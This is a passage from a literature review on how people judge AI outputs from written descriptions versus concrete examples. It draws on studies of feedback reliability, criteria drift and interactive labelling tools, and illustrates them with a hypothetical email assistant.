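| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
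| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative about personal characteristics such as race or religion; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item by each method. In total, 3,373 people took part. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. The share rose to 63% among contentious meals, where at least 20% of people's feature answers went against the majority.

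Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for why people's answers about an item's features differ from verdicts on whether it violates a rule. People who judge violations know what the judgement is for, so a third group answered the feature questions after reading that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the verdicts of people who had the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference on a sample of items. Neither did asking for the verdict after the feature questions.

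Accidental yes answers could explain part of the gap. A single one is enough to create a violation, and someone who makes this mistake on 5% of feature questions will make it at least once in three questions 14% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who had the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features individually. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline items the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes a meal or an outfit. They did not test this directly.

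The gap carried over to models trained on the answers. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on violations worked out from features and another on people's verdicts, then tested both on verdicts about new items. The first set was less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50 to 95% of the data was discarded. For the forum comments, switching to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although these results varied a good deal between training runs.

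This tests validity in a limited sense, by measuring how well feature answers can replace the verdicts of people who saw the item, with those verdicts as the standard. The gap would probably be a different size in a random collection, because the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. But an active-learning system also selects borderline cases, so the selection is fairly realistic for that use.

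The email assistant takes the same shortcut when it turns an answer into a labelling rule, because no one judges the individual emails. If the pattern holds, the labels will be stricter than the user's own judgements, especially in doubtful cases such as a mailing list that includes half the thread. However, the participants were applying a rule that someone else had written, and a user may treat exceptions to her own rule differently.

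### Reading the odds or finding them out

Rare events are a particular problem because people seem to weight them differently depending on how they learn about them. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap and study it with gambles. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains the usual method, in which a screen shows two buttons, each linked to a hidden set of payoffs. In the simplest version, a person clicks on both for free, sees one payoff per click, and then makes a single choice that counts. Other people instead read the payoffs and their odds before choosing.

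*Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* gives a standard example in which people choose between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Most people who read a description of the options take the $3, but most who have tried both options choose the gamble. The preference can also reverse in the other direction. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that most people choose a 10% chance of £10 over a certain £1 when they read about the options, but most take the £1 after learning the odds from experience.

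Both reversals fit a pattern that *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* describes, in which people overweight rare events when they read a description and underweight them when they learn from experience. The rare event is getting nothing in the first example and winning £10 in the second.

Small samples explain some of this. After ten clicks on the second gamble, 35% of people won't have seen the £10. Recent outcomes also tend to influence people more than earlier ones. But *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports that a later meta-analysis found a gap even when the odds people experienced matched those in the description. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found a gap for equally likely outcomes, so the gap isn't confined to rare events.

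Suppose that one in 50 of the messages the assistant forwards externally reveals somebody's salary. A user who reads a description that mentions this risk may give the risk too much weight and forbid all such forwarding. If she labels 20 of the messages instead, there is a 67% chance that none reveals a salary, and she may approve all such forwarding without considering the risk. A small set of labels usually reveals common exceptions but often misses rare ones.

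Choosing between gambles is only partly comparable to judging AI outputs. The gambling experiments measure a difference between choices, and there is no correct choice because people can decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A gamble's description also states a probability, which a description query usually leaves out, and a user labelling emails doesn't receive a payoff after each answer. The effect may run in the same direction for judgements of AI outputs, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size.

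### Moral dilemmas in text and in virtual reality

Research on moral dilemmas is closer to the question of what an assistant may do. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers usually present it as a short text. *Goodness behind a wheel* lists several weaknesses of this method: a text leaves out cues that people would use in a real situation, it may not arouse much emotion, readers fill the gaps differently, and small changes of wording can change their answers.

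Virtual reality restores some of what a text description omits. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, describes an experiment in which 40 people faced the trolley dilemma both in text and in virtual reality. In virtual reality, 95% made the choice that saved more lives, compared with 76% in text. This appears to be the study by Patil and colleagues, which, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, used 3D graphics on an ordinary screen instead of a headset.

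*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found a difference in the same direction. In two studies with different kinds of participants, people were more willing to kill one person to save many when they had to act in virtual reality than when they only gave a judgement. Their heart rates were also higher in virtual reality. This comparison changed the question as well as the presentation, because people decided what to do in virtual reality but otherwise said what would be right.

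Other results don't fit this pattern. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that Navarrete and colleagues found that 90% of people in virtual reality diverted the trolley, which matched earlier studies that used text. It also describes an experiment with 116 people in which 89% of those who had to act wearing a headset chose to save more lives, compared with 67% of those using an ordinary screen. The figures for ordinary screens were 95% in one study and 67% in another, so the details of the dilemma may matter as much as the format.

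Studies conflict on how emotion affects these judgements. Navarrete and colleagues found that people who were more aroused were less likely to sacrifice one person for the others, while the experiment with 40 people found the opposite. Patil and colleagues proposed instead that seeing the outcome mattered. Their graphics showed the train running people over, which may have drawn attention to the number of deaths and away from the act of diverting the train.

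This explanation is the most relevant part for AI outputs. The description "Forwards a message to someone outside the original thread" names an act but not its result. A user who opens the email, a complaint to the courier, can see that it will help find a parcel. If the description directs her attention to the act, she may reject an action that she would approve after seeing the email. No trolley experiment shows this, and she could instead approve the description but reject the email if the full text reveals a harm.

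These experiments apply only weakly to judgements of AI outputs. They measure a difference between choices in described and virtual cases, but no one on the tracks was in real danger, so even the virtual choices may not match what people would do in reality. Also, a user who judges an assistant's email isn't performing the act herself, and the email is already text.

### Agreement on named aspects

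If an overall judgement changes so easily, it may help to ask people about something more specific. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of feedback on answers to factual questions. In one, people marked three kinds of error in an answer: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. In the other, the same group of workers said which of two answers they preferred. Each took about six minutes per question.

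Wu and colleagues report that people agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better, and attribute this to more concrete definitions. When two people marked each of 300 answers, they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or badly written, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether the whole answer was complete.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. About 75% of answers lacked information, so two people who guessed at that rate would agree 62% of the time. Correcting all three figures for chance, using the error rates in the full dataset, gives kappas of roughly 0.66, 0.82 and 0.60, which are still respectable. For overall preferences, Broukhim and colleagues list earlier studies in which two people agreed 60% of the time for music, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot replies, and 73 to 77% for summaries,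 though they warn that these percentages aren't directly comparable.

Much of the improvement may also come from judging smaller units of text rather than from naming the error, since irrelevance and factual errors concerned a sentence or part of one, while a preference covered two whole answers. For missing information, which concerns the whole answer, Wu and colleagues trained their model on comparisons between answers instead of yes-or-no labels. They cite earlier work showing that comparisons are more reliable when people assess an entire text.

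The study measured reliability, and then whether the feedback produced better models. Models trained on feedback about the three kinds of error did better on all three than models trained on preferences. The test covered only what the first group was trained on, so it doesn't show whether people would find the answers better in other respects. The 2023 study used language models that are small by present standards, but the finding about human agreement doesn't depend on them.

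To ask about a named aspect, the email assistant would show the user a message and ask, "Does this reveal anything about someone's pay?" Colleagues would probably agree on this more often than on whether the message was acceptable. But according to the work on rules and features, even when people agree on every feature, a system that combines their answers can reach a different verdict from theirs. Questions about aspects can therefore be more reliable but less valid.

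### Close choices and hidden differences

A 50–50 split between two outputs may mean that people find them equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, sets out a model that separates these possibilities. Let p be the probability that a person chooses option A over option B. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is how much better A is than B after full consideration, which is close to what a valid judgement would measure. The multiplier β is how much attention the person pays to the relevant difference, and it can't be negative. η is any bias towards one option that is unrelated to its value, such as a preference for the one shown first.

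Suppose A is better by 2 units (Δ = 2) and there is no lean. With β at 1, 88% of people choose A. If the crucial detail is buried in an attachment and β falls to 0.1, only 55% do. A difference of 0.2 that everyone notices (β = 1) would also give 55%. The standard way of learning from comparisons treats both cases as nearly tied, and more votes of the same kind won't distinguish them, because the split depends only on the product of β and Δ.

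Low attention also makes labels much less informative. When β is small, the information in each label is roughly proportional to β², so cutting attention to a tenth cuts the information to about a hundredth. Xing derives the minimum number of labels needed to decide which option is better. In the example, with a 5% error rate, the minimum is 2 labels at full attention and 82 at a tenth of it, though a real method could need more.

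Uneven attention can put outputs in the wrong order even when every majority is right. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. In three separate votes, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C because the difference is hard to see, and 88% prefer B to C because the difference is obvious. The standard method gives each output a single score that fits all three votes as well as possible. If each pair gets the same number of votes, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, so the method ranks B first.

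Xing doesn't compare descriptions with full outputs, but under the model, people's judgements of the two could differ. A description lowers β if it leaves out the detail that matters, and raises it if it points to a detail most readers would miss. Its wording can also change η, since "shares" sounds better than "leaks". These effects would vary from case to case and might average to zero, as the effect did between readers and listeners. Agreement on named errors is also consistent with the model, because a question about false facts tells people where to look.

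If people have no lean, paying less attention (a lower β) can weaken a majority but cannot reverse it. So if readers and listeners really prefer different replies, either their leans differ or some replies are worth more when heard than when read. Some of the reversals could be noise from small groups.

Human votes support the model only weakly. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and tested whether a single score per language model could explain them. The part of the pattern that no set of scores can represent was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a statistically significant difference. But votes from people with different tastes, or on different kinds of prompt, could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant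 at the 5% level.

A second dataset suggests that it is useful to record how long people take to answer. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so both the right answer and the difference in closeness were known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

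An email assistant could record response times without asking extra questions. These times would be harder to interpret than those for judgements of tilted bars, where the difference is easy to see and a slow answer usually means a close choice. A user who overlooks a salary table in an attachment may immediately approve forwarding the email, and a description query gives her no attachment to open.

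## What does a written description leave out?

A written description leaves out the differences between the outputs that match it, so a single answer gives them all the same label, including any that should have a different one. Asking more people the same question doesn't solve this, because the question leaves out those differences.

### One answer for 120 emails

Suppose the email assistant's user opens all 120 forwards to people outside the original thread and finds 84 of them acceptable. The descriptor's purity is then 84/120, or 70%. If she had answered "acceptable" to the description query, she would have mislabeled the other 36 actions, or 30%, and if she had answered "not acceptable", she would have mislabeled 84.

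If a descriptor has purity π, any single label for everything it matches is wrong for at least a fraction 1 − π of those items. More answers to the same question can't reduce that minimum error, even if they are unanimous, but a better descriptor can. In this example, the message's recipient matters most.

| What the question covers | Actions | Acceptable | Best single answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
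| Forwards outside the thread | 120 | 84 | Acceptable | 36 |
| Forwards to managers | 80 | 76 | Acceptable | 4 |
| Forwards to clients | 40 | 8 | Not acceptable | 8 |

Asking two questions instead of one reduces the errors from 36 to 12, or 10% of the actions. Four of the remaining errors are messages to managers that the user would reject, and eight are messages to clients that she would approve. Knowing the type of recipient reduces the entropy of a randomly chosen forward's label from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.43 bits, which removes about half the uncertainty.

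A split reduces errors only if the best answer differs between the parts. Suppose the user would approve 50 of the 60 forwards without an attachment and 34 of the 60 with one. The best answer is "acceptable" for both groups, which produces 10 errors in the first and 26 in the second, or 36 in total. Asking a second question shows where most of the exceptions are, but it doesn't correct any labels.

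Splitting a descriptor also weakens the main advantage of a description query, which is that one answer can cover many emails. Each narrower descriptor covers fewer, and if it matches only one email, the query asks about a single case described in words.

The system can't calculate purity in advance to choose the right split. It can count the forwards to managers and to clients, but nobody knows that 84 are acceptable until someone has judged them. The usual tests of machine-written descriptors don't measure purity, so they don't help. The user might warn the system by replying "it depends", but only if she thinks of clients, whom the question doesn't mention.

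### A description can fit the sample and still be wrong

A phrase may fit nearly every case in a sample and still mislead about the cases outside it. The best evidence comes from research on slice discovery, in which an algorithm groups images that a model often gets wrong. A person looks at each group and describes what its images have in common, such as stop signs in snow. Engineers might then collect more photographs of snowy roads, which would be a waste if snow wasn't causing the errors.

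*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are true. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and looked at five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs in which the model often missed the object. For comparison, they made another 20 groups by picking missed objects at random.

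Fifteen computer science students described 12 groups of photographs each, and every group had three descriptions. For each group, a student saw up to 20 photographs, wrote one description of where the model did badly, and marked the photographs that matched it. The researchers then gathered new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

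They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of the tested descriptions were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random ones. Only the difference between Domino and the random groups was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted its group didn't predict whether it was correct. For the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.3. Even so, there is little reason to trust a description more because it fits most of its group.

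Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause this problem by looking for errors, since they may pick the worst photographs from a group on which the model usually does well. The same could happen if the email assistant collected 20 forwards that its user had rejected and described them with the phrase "goes outside the company". The phrase could match all 20, but if she had also approved 180 other messages that went outside the company, she would have accepted 90% of the messages it matches.

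The students also disagreed about what the photographs had in common. All three gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the algorithms' 40 groups, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. Each description covers a different set of new photographs, so the wording affects which cases a later decision applies to.

In this study people wrote the descriptions, whereas in a description query the system writes them. The study also measured where a model fails rather than what people find acceptable. Its main lesson probably still applies to description queries, because a language model that has seen 20 selected emails has no more information about the remaining emails than a student would. The researchers suggest that future tools should look for examples that contradict a description, since most existing tools retrieve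 examples similar to those that support it.

### Criteria that change as people look

The calculation with the 120 emails assumed that the user had a settled opinion of each one, but her opinion may depend on what she has already seen. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when they tested EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen proposes criteria in words, which the developer can edit. While it writes several possible checks for each criterion, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

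Nine developers used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, a language model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities. Five developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, but they could only do so by restarting the process. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

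People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two developers chose to grade some outputs before writing any criteria, and both found this useful. The researchers report that people who graded first still refined their criteria later.

Some of the criteria were ambiguous from the start. Every developer had one against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer didn't want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted Nike included without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and matched the second developer's grades but not the first's. If an assistant had asked both developers whether hashtags were acceptable, both would have said no, even though they wanted different outputs.

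A change of criteria isn't necessarily an improvement. The developers who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model produced, and we can't tell which from the study. Drift also makes validity harder to define, because a person's judgement of an output, even after inspecting it fully, may depend on which other outputs they have inspected. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. This kept the labels reliable, although the developer no longer thought the outputs were bad.

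The researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the model's particular outputs. A new model or prompt could start the process again. They compare this with the law, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. But the study had only nine participants, short sessions and mostly one task, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is or how many labels it would change.

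People who label data knew about drift long before language models. *Machine Teaching* (2017), citing work by Kulesza and colleagues from 2014, calls it concept evolution. In its example, someone labelling web pages about gardening first includes botanical garden pages and later decides that they don't belong. If the person has recorded those pages as a separate sub-concept, they can exclude them all with a single change instead of relabelling each one. The email assistant could likewise store its user's answers about managers and clients separately, even while they are the same, so that she can later change one without revisiting the other.

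Later work measures drift or plans for it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) points out that an AI system can seem to improve because its judges have changed. Participants rated ideas in two waves, including control ideas in both, and the researchers tuned an idea-generating system to the ratings from the first. If a person's rating of the controls had risen by half a point, the researchers subtracted half a point from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas before comparing the waves. An email assistant could similarly check for drift by occasionally asking its user to rejudge a few forwards from months ago.

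*Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes an image-labelling system whose instructions tell a language model that a concept's owner is still working out what the concept means. The owner clarifies one part of the definition, and the model rewrites that part so that other people can rate images as the owner would. The instructions warn the model about words such as "clearly" and "explicitly", which could add a condition about how visible something must be, so a revision that fills a gap can also introduce a new mistake.

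Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, study how criteria from subject experts, ordinary users and language models can complement one another. Combining these sources may make the initial list of criteria more complete, but the developers in the EvalGen study also changed the meaning of criteria already on their lists.

### Do people notice when a concept is too coarse?

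Mixed groups would be a smaller problem if people reliably noticed when a question lumped different cases together. Two experiments from Dresden test something close to this, but the evidence is indirect because participants saw the AI's concepts as sets of photographs rather than as phrases.

In both experiments, a simulated AI classified a photograph of someone near a railway as dangerous or not. It then showed five other photographs that it supposedly considered similar, to explain what it had recognised. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the photographs themselves, so they could control what each set had in common with the original.

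Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had 33 people rate 60 such explanations of five kinds.

| How the five photographs compared with the original | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Same position relative to the tracks, same action | 62.8 |
| Same position, various actions | 54.8 |
| Same position, one wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
| Same action, various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail in common, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

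Participants rated the second kind lower than the first, and about the same as sets that showed the wrong action every time. Müller had expected the two kinds to do equally well, since someone on the tracks is in danger whether they are walking or standing, and an AI that ignores the difference has arguably understood the situation better. Participants objected much more strongly when the position varied. People therefore seem to notice when a concept leaves out a feature they think is important, but they don't give an AI credit for ignoring a detail that matters less.

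This is mildly encouraging for the email assistant. If it showed its user five forwards and two went to clients, she would probably object to treating them all alike. But participants in the experiment could see the variation. The phrase "someone outside the original thread" doesn't show that some recipients are clients, so she might not notice the problem if she reads only the description.

Müller also asked participants to label each set in their own words, and these labels were often incomplete. When all five photographs showed the same position and action, 94% of the labels included the position but only 56% included the action. When the photographs shared only a surface detail, 42% of the labels included any surface feature. Some participants wrote only "person" or "man".

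People evidently leave out what they think is irrelevant, even if it is the only thing a group has in common. This keeps descriptions short but can hide a faulty rule. For example, if the assistant has learned to approve short messages, and most of the short ones happen to be routine updates, someone who looks at the approved messages may describe them as routine updates without mentioning their length.

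In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested directly whether people object to an irrelevant feature. Each of the 59 participants rated 128 explanations. Four features could either stay the same in all five photographs or vary: the person's distance from the tracks, their direction, their action, and the background. If the background never changes, the AI may be relying on it and could fail at another location. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises this kind of doubt.

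Keeping the distance the same raised the average rating from 48.5 to 60.1. The average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Forty people showed no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and five preferred it to vary. When the distance varied, participants as a group preferred a constant background, perhaps because they wanted at least something to stay the same.

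Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than the one they faced, considering only what makes a situation dangerous rather than what the AI relied on. A user could do the same with a description query by judging whether the stated reason sounds sensible rather than whether the assistant's grouping follows it.

Participants' ratings of the explanations also depended on whether they agreed with the AI's verdict. In the 2025 experiment, when the AI called a situation dangerous and participants agreed, they gave even explanations based on a surface detail an average of 44.3. When they disagreed, they gave the most precise explanations 40.7. They were free to count the verdict in their rating, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes a high rating weak evidence that people approve of the concept itself. Both studies also showed still photographs to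 people without railway expertise, and experts might be harder to satisfy.

### Teaching by telling and by showing

Experiments on teaching compare words with examples more directly, and they show that teaching in words depends on the teacher and learner being able to refer to the same features. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) uses a game in which a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot towards valuable objects. Circles gain points, triangles are worth nothing and squares lose points, and an object's colour determines how many points are gained or lost.

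The learner sees shapes and colours but not values. A teacher sees the values and can help after each of ten rounds, either by sending chat messages or by replaying the round while the learner watches. In half the conditions, the teacher also sees the shapes and colours. The table shows the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
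|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the features was no better than no teaching. Teachers who could see the features wrote general rules, such as that pink was worth a lot. The others had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help in the next round, when the objects have moved. Demonstrations didn't have this problem because the teacher only had to play well, and the learner could see which shapes and colours the teacher collected.

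The email assistant's user is in the teacher's position, and the assistant is the learner. But the teachers knew the exact value of every object and sometimes lacked the features, while the user gets a feature from a description query and has to guess the values. The result is most relevant when the assistant sorts emails by something its user can't observe or has no word for, such as an internal score of how unusual a recipient is. She can't put a useful rule about such a feature into words, but she can still say which messages she would approve.

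When both sides do have words for the features, language can teach rules that examples convey poorly. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simplified the game to eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Each kind was worth plus or minus one point. The simplest rules used one feature, such as blue objects being good. More complex rules combined features, as in "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After ten rounds, the learner had to state the value of each kind.

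Among 208 pairs, learners taught through language knew more than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. In the researchers' statistical model, language made the odds of a correct answer about 1.2 times as high for the simplest rules and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. There was also fairly weak evidence that learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that were too simple. For example, if the teacher had collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good.

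A second experiment with 284 pairs again hid the features from some teachers. Their messages taught much less, while demonstrations were largely unaffected. This supports the explanation that language did well in the first experiment because teachers could name the features. Sumers and colleagues also found that, with the more complex rules in this experiment, demonstrations were easy for teachers to give but hard for learners to interpret.

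These results favour using words for a rule such as "clients can have invoices but not drafts, and managers can have both". The user could type it in a few seconds, whereas the assistant might need many labelled emails to infer it. However, the game's rules had no exceptions, and the teachers knew them or could work them out. The teachers also chose what to write, while a person who answers a description query can only react to the system's wording. The experiments show what language can convey when the speaker knows the rule, but they don't establish that people know their own rules about email.

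### What an example leaves out

An example includes many details but doesn't show which matter. In the 2020 game, a learner who watched the teacher collect a pink circle couldn't tell whether its color, its shape, or the combination made it valuable.

The email assistant has the same problem if its user approves a message that goes to a manager, has no attachment and concerns a delivery, because any of those features could be the reason. Even given that exactly one of them matters, the assistant may need two more labels to find out which. It could first show her a message to a manager that has an attachment and isn't about a delivery. If she rejects it, the manager isn't the reason, and the assistant needs a label on another message to separate the other two features. If she can explain her reason, "managers are fine" is enough to identify it.

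Some of the evidence against descriptions also counts against examples. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 20 photographs were often not enough for three people to work out what a group had in common. In Müller's first experiment, most labels for photographs that shared only a surface detail did not mention any such detail. A phrase such as "people in red clothing" would have made clear to participants what the photographs were meant to share.

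Naming a feature helps only if it is the right one. The description "outside the original thread" names a feature, but it gives 36 wrong labels because the type of recipient matters more. The user may not think of that distinction until she sees a forward to a client. If she then rejects the message, the label "not acceptable" doesn't record that the client was the reason.

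## How can words and examples be combined in one labelling process?

Labels on examples leave out the reasons, and general answers can miss exceptions. A system can reduce both problems by using words for one part of the labelling and examples for another. INTERVAL did this by asking experts to judge rules as well as texts. The four designs below split the labelling in other ways.

| Design | Use of words | What the person judges |
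|---|---|---|
| Text search | The user's phrases find items worth labelling | Real items |
| Checked description | The user's phrase names a group of errors | How well the phrase fits the errors |
| Concrete test | The user's request has several possible meanings | The right result for one small case |
| Invented example | The system writes new text | Items that didn't exist before |

### Finding examples with words

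Some concepts are so rare that a random sample usually contains no examples, and so personal that other people can't label them reliably. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Modeling*, describe a system for image concepts of this kind, such as "gourmet tuna":

1. The user describes the concept in short phrases, including some for related things that don't count. For gourmet tuna, the user entered "seared tuna" and "tuna sushi", and excluded "canned tuna" and "tuna sandwich".
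2. The system finds the 100 images closest to each phrase, using CLIP or a similar model.
3. The user says yes or no to 100 images drawn from these results.
4. The system trains a small classifier on the answers.
5. It then searches 10 million images for those the classifier is least sure about, and the user rates another 100. This step repeats five times.

The phrases only determine which images the user sees. A poor phrase wastes some of her time but doesn't mislabel any images, whereas a poor labelling rule would. The excluded phrases are useful because they find images that the classifier could easily misclassify as positive.

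Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept. The whole process, including 600 ratings and waits while the system retrained, took 24 minutes on average. To see what the ratings added, the researchers also ranked images by how well they matched the concept's name alone. With CLIP, the average area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.55 for the name alone and 0.68 for the final classifier. The classifier trained on only the first 100 images did worse than the name, but it did better after one more round. A fuller description might have done better than the name, so this comparison doesn't show how well words alone could do.

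The study also tested how well people could pass on a concept to someone else. Each user wrote instructions for crowd workers, with notes on difficult cases and sample images. Three workers labelled each image by majority vote. On seven concepts the researchers classed as hard, classifiers trained on 600 of the user's own labels did better than those trained on 3,000 crowd-labelled images. On some easier concepts, such as hair colouring, the classifiers trained on the larger crowd-labelled set did better.

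The users also labelled the test images, which favours classifiers trained on their labels. Testing against the users' labels is sensible if the aim is to reproduce one person's judgement, but it doesn't distinguish workers who misunderstood the concept from workers who were careless.

The division into hard and easy concepts is also less informative than it sounds. Stretcu and colleagues called a concept hard if CLIP ranked images poorly from its name, so "astronaut" and "stop sign" counted as hard. The ranking's score depends partly on how many of the test images show the concept. A random ranking would score about 0.36 on average for the hard concepts and 0.52 for the easy ones. The result therefore supports using people's own labels but is weaker evidence that the labels' advantage comes from subjectivity.

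Labels from a user and from the crowd can be combined. Adding 500 crowd-labelled images to a user's 600 improved the classifiers further.

A language model could now do some of the crowd's work. Co-DETECT already has GPT-4.1 label every text while the researcher edits the instructions. But like the crowd workers, the model has only the written instructions and perhaps some examples. If the comparison with crowd workers holds for language models, the user should keep labelling the cases she finds hard to describe.

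Words can also help choose images in later rounds. A detector that has seen very few examples of a rare defect may confidently classify it as background, so a search for uncertain images will miss it. Prasad, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to See, Hard to Label*, address this with a list of named concepts at three levels. For scans of thin films, the levels are the type of defect, such as a void or drill hole; the broader family it belongs to; and aspects of its appearance, such as dark or round. CLIP matches each suspicious region to a type, and the system gives a bonus to images with concepts it has rarely selected. The concepts also give the person labelling the images a readable reason for each choice.

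After people had labelled 10% of the scans, the detector's F1 score was 0.770, against 0.756 for the strongest alternative. The advantage was largest when they had labelled 1 to 5%. The system also prioritises images that a generative model reconstructs poorly, so these figures don't show how much the named concepts contributed. The approach depends on someone listing the right concepts in advance. An email assistant whose list includes "managers" and "colleagues" but not "clients" could miss the forwards that matter most.

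### Checking a description against the data

In the second design, the user writes a description after seeing where a trained model goes wrong. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a system that immediately tests the description on images:

1. The system trains a classifier on labelled images.
2. It shows the user images from one class, with the correct predictions on the left and the wrong ones on the right.
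3. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have…" with a short phrase.
4. CLIP measures how well each image matches the phrase. The system shows the matches and gives the phrase a score, and the user can try other phrases.
5. The system divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It then retrains the classifier, concentrating on whichever group has the higher average loss.

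The score is the share of wrong predictions that match the phrase minus the share of correct predictions that match it. Machine-written descriptors are usually tested the same way, but Clarify calculates the score on images the user may have seen while writing the phrase, and it can choose the match cutoff that gives the highest score. Both differences make the score somewhat optimistic.

Seeing the matches helps the user understand a low score. Suppose a model meant to tell squares from ovals often fails on red squares. If the user types "red" and CLIP selects the wrong images, she can try "crimson". If CLIP selects the red squares but the score is still low, colour probably isn't the problem. A person who answers a description query normally doesn't get this feedback.

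Clarify also uses the phrase more safely than a labelling rule does. Every training image keeps its original label, and the phrase only changes how much weight each group gets in training, so low purity can't create wrong labels. Somebody must still label the images first, so this design can correct a model but can't replace the initial labelling.

The main test used 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but didn't need to know about machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. One was the set of bird photographs in which the background often indicates the type of bird. The other was a set of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognise blond hair. Standard models often failed on blond men. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group and overall.

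| Training method | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Hair, worst group | Hair, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average user | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group label for every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

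The results on the portraits strongly support using Clarify. A few minutes of writing brought accuracy on the worst group close to the level that otherwise required extra labels on every image, and overall accuracy fell by only about two points. On the birds, the average user raised accuracy on the worst group by six points but lowered overall accuracy by 12, a trade-off many developers would not accept.

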